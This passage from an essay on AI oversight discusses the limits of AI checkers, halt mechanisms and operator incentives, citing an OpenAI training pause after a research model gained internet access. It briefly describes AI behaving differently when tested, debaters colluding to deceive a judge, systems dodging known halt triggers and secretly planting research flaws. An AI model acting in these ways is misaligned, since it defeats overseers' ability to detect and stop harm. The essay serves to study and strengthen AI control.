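Testing an AI checker with planted faults has limits that do not apply to human reviewers. People can plant only the kinds of fault that somebody understands, and a capable checker may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The checker may also share the blind spots of the system it checks. If a system makes a harmful error once in 100 actions and the checker misses a tenth of those errors, one action in 1,000 does harm. If the checker is a copy of the same model and misses half of them, one action in 200 does harm. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced AI debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other.

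If an automated checker sends a manager a daily report that all is well, and she has no way to test it, she is not monitoring anything and so does not meet the definition of oversight that Gaube and colleagues use. Her organisation may still be safer than one with careful human reviewers if the checker is good, but that safety comes from the checker rather than from her. Her remaining role is to decide what counts as harm, have the checker tested and stop the work when the tests go badly.

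### What the power to halt adds

Stopping a system can take much less understanding than judging its work. A person who cannot follow an AI system's research can still tell that it has connected to the internet when it was supposed to be offline. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to Axios, OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August.

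OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what the company changed. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has also introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

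A halt limits how far a mistake can spread and gives people time to investigate. Thirty-five seconds is quick, but the full delay also includes the time people take to notice that something has gone wrong and decide to act. Knight Capital lost $400 million at an average of about $150,000 a second. A halt that took 35 seconds would have limited the loss to about $5 million if somebody had ordered it immediately.

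Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that control of AI depends on whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work. They add that a system that doesn't surpass people at everything can still be hard to control if organisations use it widely enough. They also caution that capability can grow faster than control without control having failed, because existing safeguards may be stronger than needed.

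Clear triggers can shorten the delay. If a company decides in advance to stop a job after any unexplained network connection, staff don't have to debate what to do when one appears. But a trigger covers only a danger that someone foresaw, and a system that could identify the triggers could avoid setting them off. A model that secretly inserted a flaw into its research would not set off the network trigger.

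The people who can shut a system down must also be willing to do it. A halt leaves expensive chips idle and may let a competitor get ahead, and most alarms will be false. Suppose a pause costs $20 million and one alarm in 50 is real. Pausing at every alarm then costs $1 billion for each real danger it stops. That is worth paying to prevent a catastrophe, but it is hard to defend after the tenth false alarm. An operator who fears for her job may wait for more evidence. It helps if she can halt the system on her own authority and justify the decision only afterwards.

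Her order also has to reach every copy. OpenAI's central system can stop jobs on OpenAI's own computers, but no developer can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) people have already downloaded. Stopping must also leave things in a safe state. A training run can usually resume from a saved copy, but stopping the billing agent could leave customers' accounts split between two databases. A hospital that has come to depend on an AI system for prescriptions may need staff who can take over within minutes. It can test whether they could cope by switching the system off for an hour on a quiet day, with the staff ready and the system available to restart.
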